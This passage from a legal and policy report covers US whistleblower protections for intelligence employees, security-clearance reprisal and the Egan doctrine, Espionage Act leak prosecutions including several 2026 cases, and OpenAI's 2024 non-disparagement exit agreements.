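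Congress gave FBI employees their own statute against retaliation, which PolicyRisk's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees* reproduces. They must first complain internally, but they can appeal the result to the Merit Systems Protection Board, or go there directly if the FBI has not decided within 180 days. The FBI also holds many secrets, so secrecy alone cannot explain why NSA employees have no similar appeal.

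### Challenging the loss of a clearance

An employee who believes that an agency took away a clearance in reprisal has to use a separate procedure, even in a civilian department. *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, official guidance on the inspectors general's shared website, directs such complaints to the agency's inspector general. If Commerce both demoted the engineer and suspended the clearance, the engineer would have to pursue the demotion through the Special Counsel and the suspension inside the department. The clearance claim would go through these steps:

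1. The agency suspends the clearance while it investigates. The employee cannot appeal a suspension of up to one year, or a longer one if the agency head certifies that it is needed to prevent imminent harm to national security.
2. If the agency then revokes the clearance, the employee has 90 days to appeal within the agency.
3. An inspector general investigates and reports to the agency head within 180 days, although the parties can agree to an extension and the inspector general can decide that more time is necessary.
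4. If the agency concludes that the revocation was a reprisal, it must restore the employee as nearly as practicable to the position he or she would have held. It may also pay compensatory damages of up to $300,000.
5. If the agency rejects the claim, the employee has 60 days to appeal to the Director of National Intelligence.

The agency should let the employee keep government employment status during the appeal "to the extent practicable". This does not guarantee a salary, and agencies often suspend staff without pay while a clearance is in doubt.

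The standard of proof also favours the agency more than in an ordinary case. Once the employee has shown that the disclosure contributed to the decision, the agency can defeat the claim by showing that it would more likely than not have made the same decision anyway. In an ordinary case, the 1989 Act requires the agency to show this by "clear and convincing" evidence. Whoever decides the appeal must also give "the utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the threat to national security, even though in many reprisal cases the employee says the agency invented or exaggerated that threat.

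Sending the final appeal to the Director is also a problem when the original complaint was about the Director. If the 2025 whistleblower who complained about Tulsi Gabbard had lost a clearance because of the complaint while she was Director, the appeal would have gone to her office.

### The external review panel

An employee who has completed the agency's internal process can ask for a review by a panel of three inspectors general. The directive created the panel in 2012, and Congress wrote it into law in 2019 (U.S. Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense § 3236*). The panel can consider both personnel actions and the loss of a clearance. The employee must apply in writing within 60 days of the final decision, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's published procedures.

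The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community decides whether to convene a review panel, and the statute sets no test for that decision. The same official normally chairs the panel and chooses two other inspectors general to serve on it, neither of them from the agency whose decision is under review. The panel then has 270 days to finish its review.

The panel's finding does not bind the agency head. If the panel concludes that the agency retaliated, it "may recommend" that the agency restore the employee's position or reconsider the clearance. The agency head has 90 days to fully consider the recommendation and tell the panel and the Director what action he or she has taken. An agency head who considers the recommendation and reports taking no action has complied with the statute. If the agency head does not reply, the Director must inform the president. The intelligence committees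 receive an annual report on the panels' recommendations and the agencies' responses, so a refusal may embarrass the agency.

The agency must therefore provide a remedy when it finds against itself, but may refuse one when three outside inspectors general find against it. The process is also slow. An employee who files every appeal on the first possible day could wait through a one-year clearance suspension, then 180 days for the inspector general's report, 270 for the panel and 90 for the agency head's answer. That comes to 905 days, or about two and a half years, not counting the time the agency takes to decide the internal appeal or the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community takes to convene the panel.

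Agencies can also avoid these rules altogether. Under a note to the 2014 legislation, neither prohibition applies if the agency dismisses the employee at the same time under one of several summary powers and tells the intelligence committees within 30 days. That notice may discourage abuse, but it does not give the employee a hearing. For most of these summary powers, the Director or the agency head only has to find that the dismissal is in the interest of the United States. The directive was stricter for the same powers. It required the official to determine personally that ordinary dismissal procedures were incompatible with national security, and to notify the agency's inspector general promptly.

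### Why the clearance is the weak point

An agency can punish a whistleblower without proving poor work or misconduct by taking away the employee's clearance. The employee then no longer meets a requirement of the job, and the agency can dismiss him or her for that reason. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents intelligence employees, told Congress in 2006 that agencies retaliated against cleared whistleblowers by suspending, denying or revoking their clearances, among other ways. In his testimony, posted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), he called the existing protections so weak that he rarely considered using them. The directive and the 2014 statute later made this form of retaliation unlawful, but neither gave the employee a way to have a court decide whether it had happened.

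The main obstacle is *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a Navy facility that serviced Trident submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of past convictions and a drinking problem, then dismissed him because every job at the facility required one. Egan was not a whistleblower. The Court had to decide whether the Board, in reviewing his dismissal, could also review the reasons for denying the clearance.

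The Court held by five votes to three that the Board could not decide whether the Navy was right to deny Egan a clearance. The Board could check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one, whether it had followed the proper procedures, and whether it could have moved Egan to another job. The Court reasoned that the president's constitutional powers include control over access to national security information, and that granting a clearance involves predicting how someone will behave, which outsiders are poorly placed to second-guess. But it left room for Congress to change this rule through specific legislation.

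In *Hesse v. Department of State* (2000), the appeals court that reviews most of the Board's decisions applied the same rule to whistleblower claims. This matters most for the engineer at Commerce, who can challenge a demotion before the Board under the 1989 Act's favourable standard of proof. If the department instead revokes the engineer's clearance and then dismisses the engineer for not having one, the Board can review whether the department followed the required procedures but not why it revoked the clearance, which leaves the engineer in much the same position as a colleague at the NSA.

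Courts have extended *Egan* well beyond the Board. When a man named Hegab sued the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, a judge held that *Egan* and later decisions "flatly prohibited" the court from deciding whether the agency had revoked a clearance for unconstitutional reasons. The judge explained that he would have to review the merits to separate a genuine security concern from a pretext, according to FAS's *Court Says Review of Security Clearance Dispute is “Prohibited”*. A federal appeals court took a similar view in *Lee v. Garland* in October 2024. It refused to consider claims of discrimination and of punishment for protected speech, according to *Court Denies Judicial Review in Security Clearance Revocation Discrimination Case*, an account by the law firm Tully Rinckey.

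An employee may still be able to challenge the procedure. Lawyers from the same firm, writing in FEDweek, describe an exception that lets a court examine whether the agency provided the required procedural protections, although Lee apparently did not invoke it. In April 2026 another appeals court rejected a former Homeland Security employee's claim that the department had stalled his clearance because he had complained of disability discrimination. The court also corrected the lower court, holding that *Egan* limits what judges may review but does not deprive them of jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). That distinction may help someone whose case raises other issues.

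### Should a court be able to decide?

Gilchrist (2017) argues that intelligence employees who lose a clearance after blowing the whistle are left completely without recourse, and that judges should hear their claims. Gilchrist reasons that these disputes have little in common with battlefield decisions and are usually claims of discrimination or retaliation, which courts decide all the time. In *Where We Stand on President Obama’s “Policy Directive” on National Security Whistleblowers*, an article for the National Whistleblower Center, Orr objects that the directive lets agencies judge their own retaliation without external review. Orr overlooks the panel of inspectors general, and Gilchrist's "completely" is too strong because employees have an internal appeal. But both are right about the result, since an employee who persuades every outside reviewer still cannot make the agency act.

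The government's case for keeping these disputes out of court rests partly on the Constitution. In *Whistleblower Protections for Classified Disclosures* (1998), the Justice Department told the House Intelligence Committee that Congress could not override the president's authority over classified information. It opposed the Senate's bill on disclosures to Congress but accepted the House's, which left room for that authority. The government also has practical reasons. If an agency suspects an employee because of an intercepted message or a foreign informant, it may be unable to defend its decision in court without exposing the source. A mistaken order to restore a clearance could also do lasting damage, whereas a mistaken revocation mainly harms one person. That last reason is weaker when the person is a whistleblower, because colleagues who see what happened may decide not to report the next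 danger.

A court could avoid some of these difficulties by looking only at motive. It could ask who knew about the disclosure, how soon the security inquiry followed, and whether the agency had ignored similar conduct by other employees. Judges already handle classified evidence in criminal trials under special procedures. But if the agency says that it would have revoked the clearance anyway, the judge would have to decide how serious the security concern was, a question that *Egan* puts off limits. Congress could probably authorise at least some review of this kind, given the room that *Egan* left. It declined to do so in the 2014 statute, which states that nothing in the section permits judicial review or a private lawsuit over the merits of a clearance decision.

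Secrecy and judges' lack of expertise do not justify leaving the external panel's findings unenforceable, because the panel's members are inspectors general who already work with classified information inside the executive branch. A binding decision from them would not put any secrets before a court. Such a decision would still depend on the independence of officials whom the president can remove, and on the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community agreeing to convene a panel. The constitutional objection would largely disappear if the president ordered agency heads to carry out the panel's recommendations, which he or she could do without waiting for Congress.

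## What happens to a cleared employee who tells the press?

The rules against reprisal do not protect a cleared employee who gives classified information to a journalist. The employee will normally lose the clearance and the job, and may go to prison under the Espionage Act of 1917. Leak prosecutions usually rest on section 793 or section 798, neither of which requires the defendant to have dealt with a foreign power.

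### What prosecutors must prove

| | Section 793(d) | Section 793(e) | Section 798 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant | Someone with lawful access to the material | Someone with unauthorised possession or access | Anyone |
| Material | Documents or information relating to the national defense | The same | Classified information about codes or communications intelligence |
| Conduct | Giving it to a person not entitled to receive it, or keeping it after an official demands it back | Giving it to a person not entitled to receive it, or keeping it, even if nobody asks for it | Giving it to an unauthorised person, publishing it, or using it against US interests |
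| State of mind | Wilful; for information, also reason to believe that it could injure the United States or help any foreign nation | The same | Knowing and wilful |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |

Section 793 protects national defense information and does not mention classification. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read "national defense" broadly to include the armed forces and related defense preparations. Later courts required that the government have held the information closely and that its disclosure be capable of damaging the United States or helping an enemy. A "top secret" marking is strong evidence on both points, but a defendant can still dispute them.

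Suppose the engineer in the running example works at the NSA and gives a newspaper the failed test result, which shows that a model the agency uses would help somebody make a biological weapon. A jury could easily find that the result relates to the national defense. The reporter has no clearance and so is not entitled to receive it, which is why the disclosure can be a crime. Giving the same document to a cleared inspector general can be lawful because the inspector general is entitled to receive it.

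What prosecutors must prove also depends on the form of the disclosure. Courts have generally held that the "reason to believe" requirement applies only to information, such as something the engineer describes from memory, and not to documents. If the engineer hands over the report itself, prosecutors must show only that the engineer acted wilfully, which roughly means knowing that the law forbade it. They can usually prove this with the engineer's security training and signed secrecy agreement. In *United States v. Rosen* (2006), which involved two lobbyists who had passed on information orally, the judge also required proof of a bad-faith purpose to harm the United States or help a foreign government. Another judge in the same court later declined to apply that standard to a former CIA officer.

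Section 798 covers fewer subjects, but a violation is easier to prove. Prosecutors do not have to show that the disclosure could cause harm, only that the information was classified and fell into one of the listed categories. The section could apply to the engineer if the test result revealed how the NSA used the model on intercepted messages. It does not prohibit giving information to a congressional committee that lawfully demands it.

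Prosecutors can charge each document as a separate count, so the theoretical maximum penalty rises quickly. A conviction can also end a federal pension. John Bolton, a former national security adviser, pleaded guilty under the Act in 2026 in a case that did not involve a leak to the press. According to the Justice Department, he can no longer collect federal retirement pay and agreed to a $2.25 million fine.

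### Why a good motive is no defence

The leading decision is *United States v. Morison* (1988). Samuel Morison, a civilian analyst for the Navy, also worked part-time for the publisher of *Jane's Defence Weekly*, a British magazine. In 1984 he sent the magazine three classified satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction. He said he wanted the public to understand the threat from the Soviet navy. Prosecutors pointed out that he also wanted a full-time job with the publisher.

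Morison argued that Congress had aimed the Act at spies, not at people who talk to the press. A federal appeals court disagreed because section 793 applies to "whoever" discloses the material and because Congress had dealt with spying for foreign governments separately, in section 794. The court also held that the First Amendment did not entitle him to give away the government's secrets.

Some of the three judges were more comfortable with the result than others. Judge Wilkinson accepted that leaks can inform public debate but doubted that a court could weigh the harm of one disclosure without knowing a lot about other intelligence operations. Judge Phillips thought the Act was poorly suited to prosecuting leaks, but he voted to uphold the conviction because the trial judge had told the jury that the material must be closely held and potentially damaging.

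*Morison* still left defendants able to argue that "wilful" conduct means conduct with a bad purpose, but later judges have mostly rejected that argument. In the 2012 prosecution of the former CIA officer John Kiriakou, the judge ruled that his motives for speaking to journalists were irrelevant. The military judge who tried Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, largely kept her motives out of the part of the trial that decided guilt. In 1973, Daniel Ellsberg's lawyer had asked him in court why he copied a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the judge would not let him answer.

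Section 793 also does not let a jury acquit on the ground that a disclosure did more good than harm. A defendant can raise both motive and public benefit at sentencing, after a conviction or guilty plea.

### The lifelong secrecy agreement

A cleared employee who avoids prosecution may still face a civil suit. Everyone who receives a clearance signs a secrecy agreement with no end date. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence also agree to prepublication review, which means submitting books, articles and speeches about their work to the government before anyone else sees them.

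The Supreme Court upheld the CIA's prepublication review requirement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA analyst, published a book about the agency's chaotic departure from Saigon without submitting it for review. For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that the book contained no classified information. The Court still ruled against Snepp 6–3, without hearing oral argument, and let the government take all his earnings from the book. It reasoned that Snepp had violated a position of trust and that the agency, not the author, had to judge what was safe to publish. Justice Stevens objected in dissent that the government was collecting the profits of a book that had revealed no secrets.

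*Snepp* remains the law. In 2021 a federal appeals court relied on it to reject five former officials' challenge to the review system, and the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal. The government also won a judgment of more than $5 million against Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, over a memoir and speeches that he had not submitted for review.

Under an earlier appeals court decision, *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), reviewers can remove classified information but not criticism. A former NSA engineer could therefore publish an article calling the agency careless with AI, a kind of criticism that a non-disparagement clause would forbid at a private lab. But the engineer would have to show the article to the agency first and wait for an answer, which is a serious drawback if the article warns of imminent danger.

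### Eight cases

The table lists the best-known prosecutions. Most of the defendants have called themselves whistleblowers, or their supporters have, although the term fits Morison poorly.

| Person | What the person disclosed | Official channels tried first | Main charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Ellsberg, 1971 | The Pentagon Papers, a secret history of US decisions on Vietnam | Asked members of Congress to make it public | Espionage Act, theft, conspiracy | Judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct |
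| Samuel Morison, 1984 | Three satellite photographs | None known | Section 793(d) and (e), theft | Two years in prison; pardoned in 2001 |
| Thomas Drake, 2006 | Information about waste at the NSA, which he says was unclassified | Supervisors, inspectors general, congressional committees | Section 793(e), for keeping documents; obstruction; false statements | All ten felony counts dropped; probation for a misdemeanour |
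| John Kiriakou, 2007–2009 | Identities of CIA personnel | None known | Section 793(d), a law protecting covert agents' identities, false statements | 30 months for revealing a covert officer's identity |
| Chelsea Manning, 2010 | More than 700,000 military and diplomatic documents | Raised one concern with a superior | Section 793(e), aiding the enemy, others | Acquitted of aiding the enemy; 35 years on other charges, cut to about seven by President Obama |
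| Edward Snowden, 2013 | NSA surveillance programmes | Says he raised concerns with colleagues and superiors; the NSA disputes this | Sections 793(d) and 798, theft | Went to Russia before he could face trial |
| Reality Winner, 2017 | One NSA report on Russian interference in the 2016 election | None known | Section 793(e) | 63 months |
| Daniel Hale, 2013–2015 | Documents on drone killings | None known | Sections 793 and 798, theft | 45 months |

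The outcomes do not match the public value of what each person revealed. Winner received more than five years for leaking a single report about an attack on an American election, while Morison received two years for leaking photographs of a foreign ship. A court martial sentenced Manning for leaking an enormous quantity of material, much of which she could not have read. Trying an official channel first did not give anyone a legal defence. Ellsberg went free only because the government had burgled his psychiatrist's office and wiretapped him.

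### Thomas Drake

Drake had gone further through official channels than anyone else in the table. He started work as a senior NSA employee on 11 September 2001 and soon had two complaints. The first was about Trailblazer, a system for sorting through digital communications that contractors were building at a cost of more than $1 billion. The NSA had chosen it over ThinThread, a much cheaper system that its own staff had designed with privacy safeguards. His second complaint was that the warrantless surveillance the agency began after the attacks was illegal.

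Drake took his concerns to his superiors, to the NSA's inspector general and to congressional investigators. In September 2002, three former NSA employees and a former House Intelligence Committee staff member took the complaint about Trailblazer to the Defense Department's inspector general. Drake, who still worked at the NSA, became an important source for that investigation. The investigation's report, finished in December 2004, supported much of the complaint but was classified. The NSA later abandoned Trailblazer.

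In 2006 Drake began exchanging encrypted emails with a reporter at *The Baltimore Sun*, who wrote a series of articles about mismanagement at the NSA. He has always said that he gave her only unclassified information. Meanwhile, the FBI was looking for whoever had told *The New York Times* about the warrantless surveillance. In July 2007 agents searched the homes of the four people who had signed the complaint to the inspector general, and in November they searched Drake's. He was not the *Times*'s source. He spoke to the agents several times and admitted that he had been in contact with the *Sun*.

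A grand jury indicted him in April 2010 on ten felony counts. Five were for keeping national defense information, and the other five were for obstructing justice and lying to the FBI. None were for giving classified information to the reporter.

The case weakened as the trial approached. One of the five documents had been marked "unclassified" on the NSA's internal network, and the agency declassified another soon after the indictment. J. William Leonard, who had supervised the government's classification system under President George W. Bush, said this second document should never have been secret. In June 2011, the judge ruled that prosecutors would have to reveal more about some of the documents than the NSA was willing to make public. Prosecutors withdrew that evidence and, days before the trial, dropped every felony count. Drake pleaded guilty to exceeding his authorised use of a computer,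 a misdemeanour, and received a year's probation and 240 hours of community service.

The judge, Richard Bennett, imposed no fine and criticised the government for taking more than two years after the search to indict Drake. By then Drake had lost his clearance and his NSA career and was working in an Apple shop.

Drake eventually went to the press, so the government did not prosecute him simply for filing a complaint. But his part in the complaint seems to have helped make him a suspect. In 2016 John Crane, a former senior official in the Defense Department inspector general's office, alleged that colleagues had revealed Drake's role to the Justice Department and destroyed records that might have helped his defence. If Crane is right, Drake's use of the official channel helped the government build its case against him. The charges also show why an employee preparing a complaint should not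 keep supporting papers at home, because section 793(e) punishes keeping them even if nobody else sees them.

### Two prosecutions in 2026

Aurelio Perez-Lugones is a systems engineer with a top-secret clearance who worked for a government contractor. FBI agents arrested him on 8 January 2026. Two weeks later a grand jury indicted him on five counts of transmitting national defense information and one of retaining it, all under section 793(e), according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention of Classified National Defense Information Charges*. (The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *DOD contractor charged with leaking classified documents to reporter* (2026) lists him as not charged under the Espionage Act, but section 793 is part of it.)

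Prosecutors allege that he searched for intelligence reports, printed or copied them, took them out of a secure facility and sent information from them to a reporter, who used it in at least five articles. Southern Maryland News Net reported two further allegations. Prosecutors say he pasted screenshots of reports into Word documents to hide what he was reading, and that agents found a document marked secret in a lunch box in his car. He has not been convicted.

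The reporter was Hannah Natanson of *The Washington Post*. On 14 January, before the indictment, FBI agents searched her home and took her phone, two laptops and a watch. Cole, Polantz and Voytek report in *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter* that the government has not charged her or the newspaper. The *Post* told the court that the devices held years of contacts with other sources, so the search threatened to expose employees who had nothing to do with Perez-Lugones. Magistrate Judge William Porter ordered the government not to examine the devices and then, in February, refused its request to search them.

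Perez-Lugones had not entered a plea when the grand jury indicted him. CBS News reported that his lawyers later told a judge they were not ready for a hearing and consented to his detention, although he may still seek release. A prosecutor said Perez-Lugones had told investigators he was angry about "recent government activity". That might be the start of a whistleblower's explanation or just a grievance, but Cole and colleagues do not say that he claimed to be a whistleblower or had earlier complained through official channels.

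The second defendant, Ian Brinksman, worked for the CIA and then for one of its contractors. The FBI arrested him on 23 October 2026 on a charge of unlawfully transmitting national defense information, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026). He allegedly gave it to Aída Chávez, a journalist he was dating. Gosztola (2026), in *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack*, says her newsletter published the articles in question between 11 March and 5 October, and that they drew on CIA reports about Israel and the war with Iran.

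The evidence made public so far is circumstantial. An FBI affidavit says that Brinksman opened five classified reports unrelated to his work and communicated with the journalist around the times he viewed them. Investigators identified nobody else who had opened all five reports and viewed all five articles, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). This is suggestive but does not show what he told her. Poulson's *CIA contractor granted pre-trial release due to lack of “fact-based evidence”* (2026) reports that, at a hearing on 27 October, prosecutors admitted that agents had found no classified papers at his home, and an FBI agent could not say whether the articles had relied on more than one source. The search of his digital devices had barely begun.

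Prosecutors wanted to keep Brinksman in jail because he could sell or reveal the secrets he remembered. His lawyer, Geremy Kamens, replied that the same argument would justify detaining anyone charged with the offence. Porter, the magistrate judge who had dealt with Natanson's devices, ordered his release, and Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the order the next day. Gosztola (2026) reports in *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail* that Brinksman must live with his mother, wear a location monitor and avoid contact with Chávez. Gosztola calls bail in such cases "incredibly rare", which is an overstatement, since Drake, Kiriakou and Hale were all free for most or all of the time before their trial dates.

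Chávez wrote in September that she had published classified CIA assessments because the public deserved to know about them. Brinksman has not given that reason, at least in the accounts by Gosztola and Poulson, both of whom are sympathetic to him. He faces up to ten years in prison. Porter thought the closest precedent was Henry Frese, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who received 30 months for leaking to a journalist he was dating. Kamens instead compared Brinksman with David Petraeus, the former CIA director, who gave notebooks containing highly classified information to his biographer and lover. Petraeus pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received two years' probation and a $100,000 fine. Much of the difference between Frese's and Petraeus's sentences comes from the charges prosecutors chose.

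### Should the law allow a public-interest defence?

A public-interest defence would let a defendant admit to a disclosure and argue that its value to the public outweighed its harm. Benkler (2014) proposed one version in *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers*. The defendant would have to show that they reasonably believed the disclosure revealed a substantial violation of law or a substantial systemic error, and that they took care to limit the harm. In 2020 Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress, introduced a bill that would have let defendants raise the purpose of their disclosures, but it did not pass.

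Snowden's case shows why supporters want such a defence. He revealed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls, which the officials and judges who knew about the programme had allowed for years. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute the government relied on did not authorise the collection, and Congress ended the programme in its existing form. Yet if Snowden stood trial, the jury would probably hear little or nothing about the programme's illegality, because it has no bearing on what the prosecution must prove.

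The government's main reply is that one employee cannot judge the harm. An analyst who reads a report may not know which informant or intercepted line produced it, and a foreign intelligence service may be able to combine a seemingly harmless detail with others it already has. An employee who discovers the mistake later cannot take the disclosure back. Snowden's case also supports the government's side, because he took a great deal of material about foreign intelligence that had nothing to do with Americans' telephone records. To rebut the defence at trial, prosecutors might also have to explain the harm and reveal further secrets. They might drop a sound case to avoid doing so, as they dropped a weak one against Drake.

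This reply is strongest when the employee knows only a fragment of an operation, and weaker when the secret is the employee's own work. The engineer who ran the failed test on the AI model probably understands better than most officials what publishing the result would give away, and could warn that a test had failed without describing how the model helps. But the engineer might not know that the agency was already quietly fixing the fault, or that a foreign government was trying to steal that model. Officials, though, have reasons to exaggerate harm, as the declassified document in Drake's case suggests.

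Canada's secrecy law offers a compromise by giving people permanently bound to secrecy a public-interest defence. To use it, they must normally first report the matter internally, then to an independent review body, and wait a reasonable time for each to respond. They may skip these steps only when disclosure is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. The defence applies only to disclosures that expose offences, so it might help the engineer in version A, where leaving out the test result broke the law, but not in version B, where the omission was just as dangerous but lawful.

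Requiring an employee to try official channels first answers much of the objection about individual judgement, because somebody with wider knowledge can explain why the secret matters. The requirement would also have excluded most of the people in the table. But it is fair only if those channels work within a known time. The whistleblower who complained about Director Gabbard in 2025 waited 257 days for the complaint to reach Congress through the urgent-concern route, and a court would have to decide how much of that wait was reasonable.

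## What did OpenAI's exit agreements forbid, and what changed after 2024?

A private AI lab can threaten its critics financially, although it cannot invoke the Espionage Act to protect its business secrets. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company and warned them that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) revealed the practice in Vox on 17 May. Vox published a second report with the contracts five days later, so most of the terms are now on record. What OpenAI's executives knew about them remains in dispute.

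### The letter and the release

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, as units that gave them a share of the company's future profits. The units vested, meaning employees earned them in stages, normally a quarter after one year and the rest monthly over the next three. Staff at technology companies usually regard vested equity as theirs, like salary they have already been paid.

In its standard letter to people who resigned, OpenAI (2024) required them to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep any vested units. But the release, a separate document, became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days.

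A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue, and employers often pay severance to get one. OpenAI's release offered no new money. The employee received only the right to keep units that had already vested, and in return agreed to:

- give up legal claims over the employment, including claims of whistleblowing and retaliation, except where the law does not let people waive them;
- make no disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI, its officers or its investors in a way reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation, with no end date;
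- keep a wide range of business information confidential, including the company's policies, staffing and "philosophies";
- keep the terms of the release secret for ever, except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family;
- settle disputes by private arbitration instead of in court.

If an employee broke the promises on secrecy or disparagement, OpenAI could recover the equity and its legal costs.

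The release did make exceptions that let a former employee file charges with a state or federal agency and give information to its investigations. Suppose the engineer in the running example had worked at OpenAI, resigned over the missing test result and signed the release. The engineer could have answered questions from an agency that was already investigating. It is less clear whether the engineer could have volunteered the result to an agency that had not opened an investigation. The exceptions did not mention Congress. Telling a newspaper that OpenAI was careless with dangerous tests would have put the engineer's equity at risk.

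### How OpenAI could cancel equity or block its sale

OpenAI's power over vested units came from other documents. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set the rules for an entity through which staff held their equity. It gave the company four ways to put pressure on a former employee:

1. It could cancel the units of anyone who did not sign a general release within 60 days of leaving.
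2. It could remove a holder whose continued membership it judged, in good faith, to be materially harmful to its interests, and then cancel that person's units.
3. It could buy out a former employee's units at any time for their "fair market value".
4. It could decide who took part in tender offers, the occasional sales that it arranged for people who held units.

The second power was broad because a company could easily regard public criticism as materially harmful. The fourth was important because OpenAI was privately held, so employees could not sell their units on a stock exchange. Someone shut out of tender offers might own units worth millions of dollars and be unable to turn them into cash.

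The agreement also weakened OpenAI's legal position. The clause requiring a general release of claims, which concerns lawsuits, did not mention disparagement. OpenAI could have replied that the same clause let it decide the form and substance of the release, but an arbitrator might still have doubted that this extended to a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

In emails from spring 2024 that Vox reviewed, one departing employee asked for another week, and an OpenAI representative replied that the release required a signature within seven days. A second asked for two more weeks and learned that not signing "could impact your equity". When another former employee hired a lawyer and declined to sign, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel the equity and told the employee in new papers that anyone who did not sign could not take part in future tender offers. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a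 California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

### Why the practice stayed hidden

The provision on cancelling equity dated from 2019, according to a message to staff from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. The secrecy clause helps explain why the provision took five years to become public. Piper reports that even acknowledging the agreement would have breached it. The text is slightly narrower, since it forbids revealing the "terms", but this made little practical difference. A former employee who told a reporter "I promised not to criticise OpenAI" would have revealed a term. If the employee told a spouse and the spouse told a friend, the employee was also in breach.

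Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee was silent because of a contract or because they had no complaints. Job applicants could not learn the exit terms from people who had left. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an essay written soon after the disclosures, reports that the terms affected hundreds of former employees and that many current employees did not know about them. The government's secrecy agreements also last for life, but anyone can read the standard form before applying for a clearance.

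The secrecy clause could not bind someone who refused to sign it, as Daniel Kokotajlo did in April 2024.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. He resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million, according to a *New York Times* report carried by the NZ Herald. Elsewhere he estimated it was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. On those figures, the family would have had about $300,000 left without the equity.

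If Kokotajlo signed, he would keep the $1.7 million but lose the right to criticise OpenAI, and any later criticism would put the money at risk again. With a 50% chance of OpenAI cancelling his units, refusing meant an expected loss of $850,000. With a 10% chance, it was still $170,000. These averages understate the pressure on someone with most of his savings in the units, because he would either keep everything or lose nearly all of it. The benefits of his speaking freely would go mostly to other people. An arrangement like this could silence most employees even if they thought OpenAI would probably never cancel anyone's units.

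Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose the equity. His refusal preserved his right to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from publishing its secrets.

Kokotajlo later described, among other things, a 2022 test in India of a new version of Microsoft's Bing search engine. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft ran the test without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the *Times* published its report, Microsoft acknowledged that the test had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

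### What OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources saw this as a change of policy. On 18 May, Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on X. He confirmed that the exit papers had included a provision about cancelling equity, repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote that he had not known about it but should have.

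The signatures on the documents cast doubt on that account but don't disprove it. Altman signed the 2023 agreement that created the cancellation powers, but he may not have read the clause on releases, which is on page 51. Kwon could less easily have missed the condition, because the exit letter he signed states it in one plain sentence on the first page. Kwon told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and he accepted blame for the delay. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to the rival lab Anthropic, alleged in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew.

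Altman and other executives answered employees' questions about the contract at a meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI sent former employees a memo, which CNBC saw. The table draws on the memo and the company's public statements.

| Term | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| Cancelling vested units | Promised never to do so, whether or not the person had signed |
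| Non-disparagement clause | Dropped it from standard exit papers and freed former staff from it, unless the clause was mutual |
| Non-solicitation clause | Promised not to enforce it |
| Exclusion from tender offers | Made no firm promise in May; told staff in June 2024 that former employees would have equal access |
| Buying out units at fair market value | Did not address it |
| Secrecy of the release's terms | Did not address it |
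| Confidentiality of business information | Kept it in force |

OpenAI released a majority of former employees from their non-disparagement clauses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exception was for mutual clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Senior people are more likely to negotiate such terms, so some of those who knew most may still be bound by them.

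The memo may also be less secure than a new contract, because the original release required both parties to sign any amendment. A former employee who criticised OpenAI in reliance on the memo would have a good argument that the company could not go back on it, but might have to make that argument in private arbitration. OpenAI's promise covered people who had not signed the release, so Kokotajlo should have kept his units after all.

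Some former employees have since acted as though the promise holds. Markov's declaration accompanied a brief that 12 of them filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In July 2026 the researcher Andrew Ho left OpenAI and the next morning publicly warned his former colleagues that the leading labs were overvalued. According to Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, he still held about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until after the company's stock market listing. His case is only weak evidence about safety warnings, since he was criticising a valuation.

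### The "right to warn"

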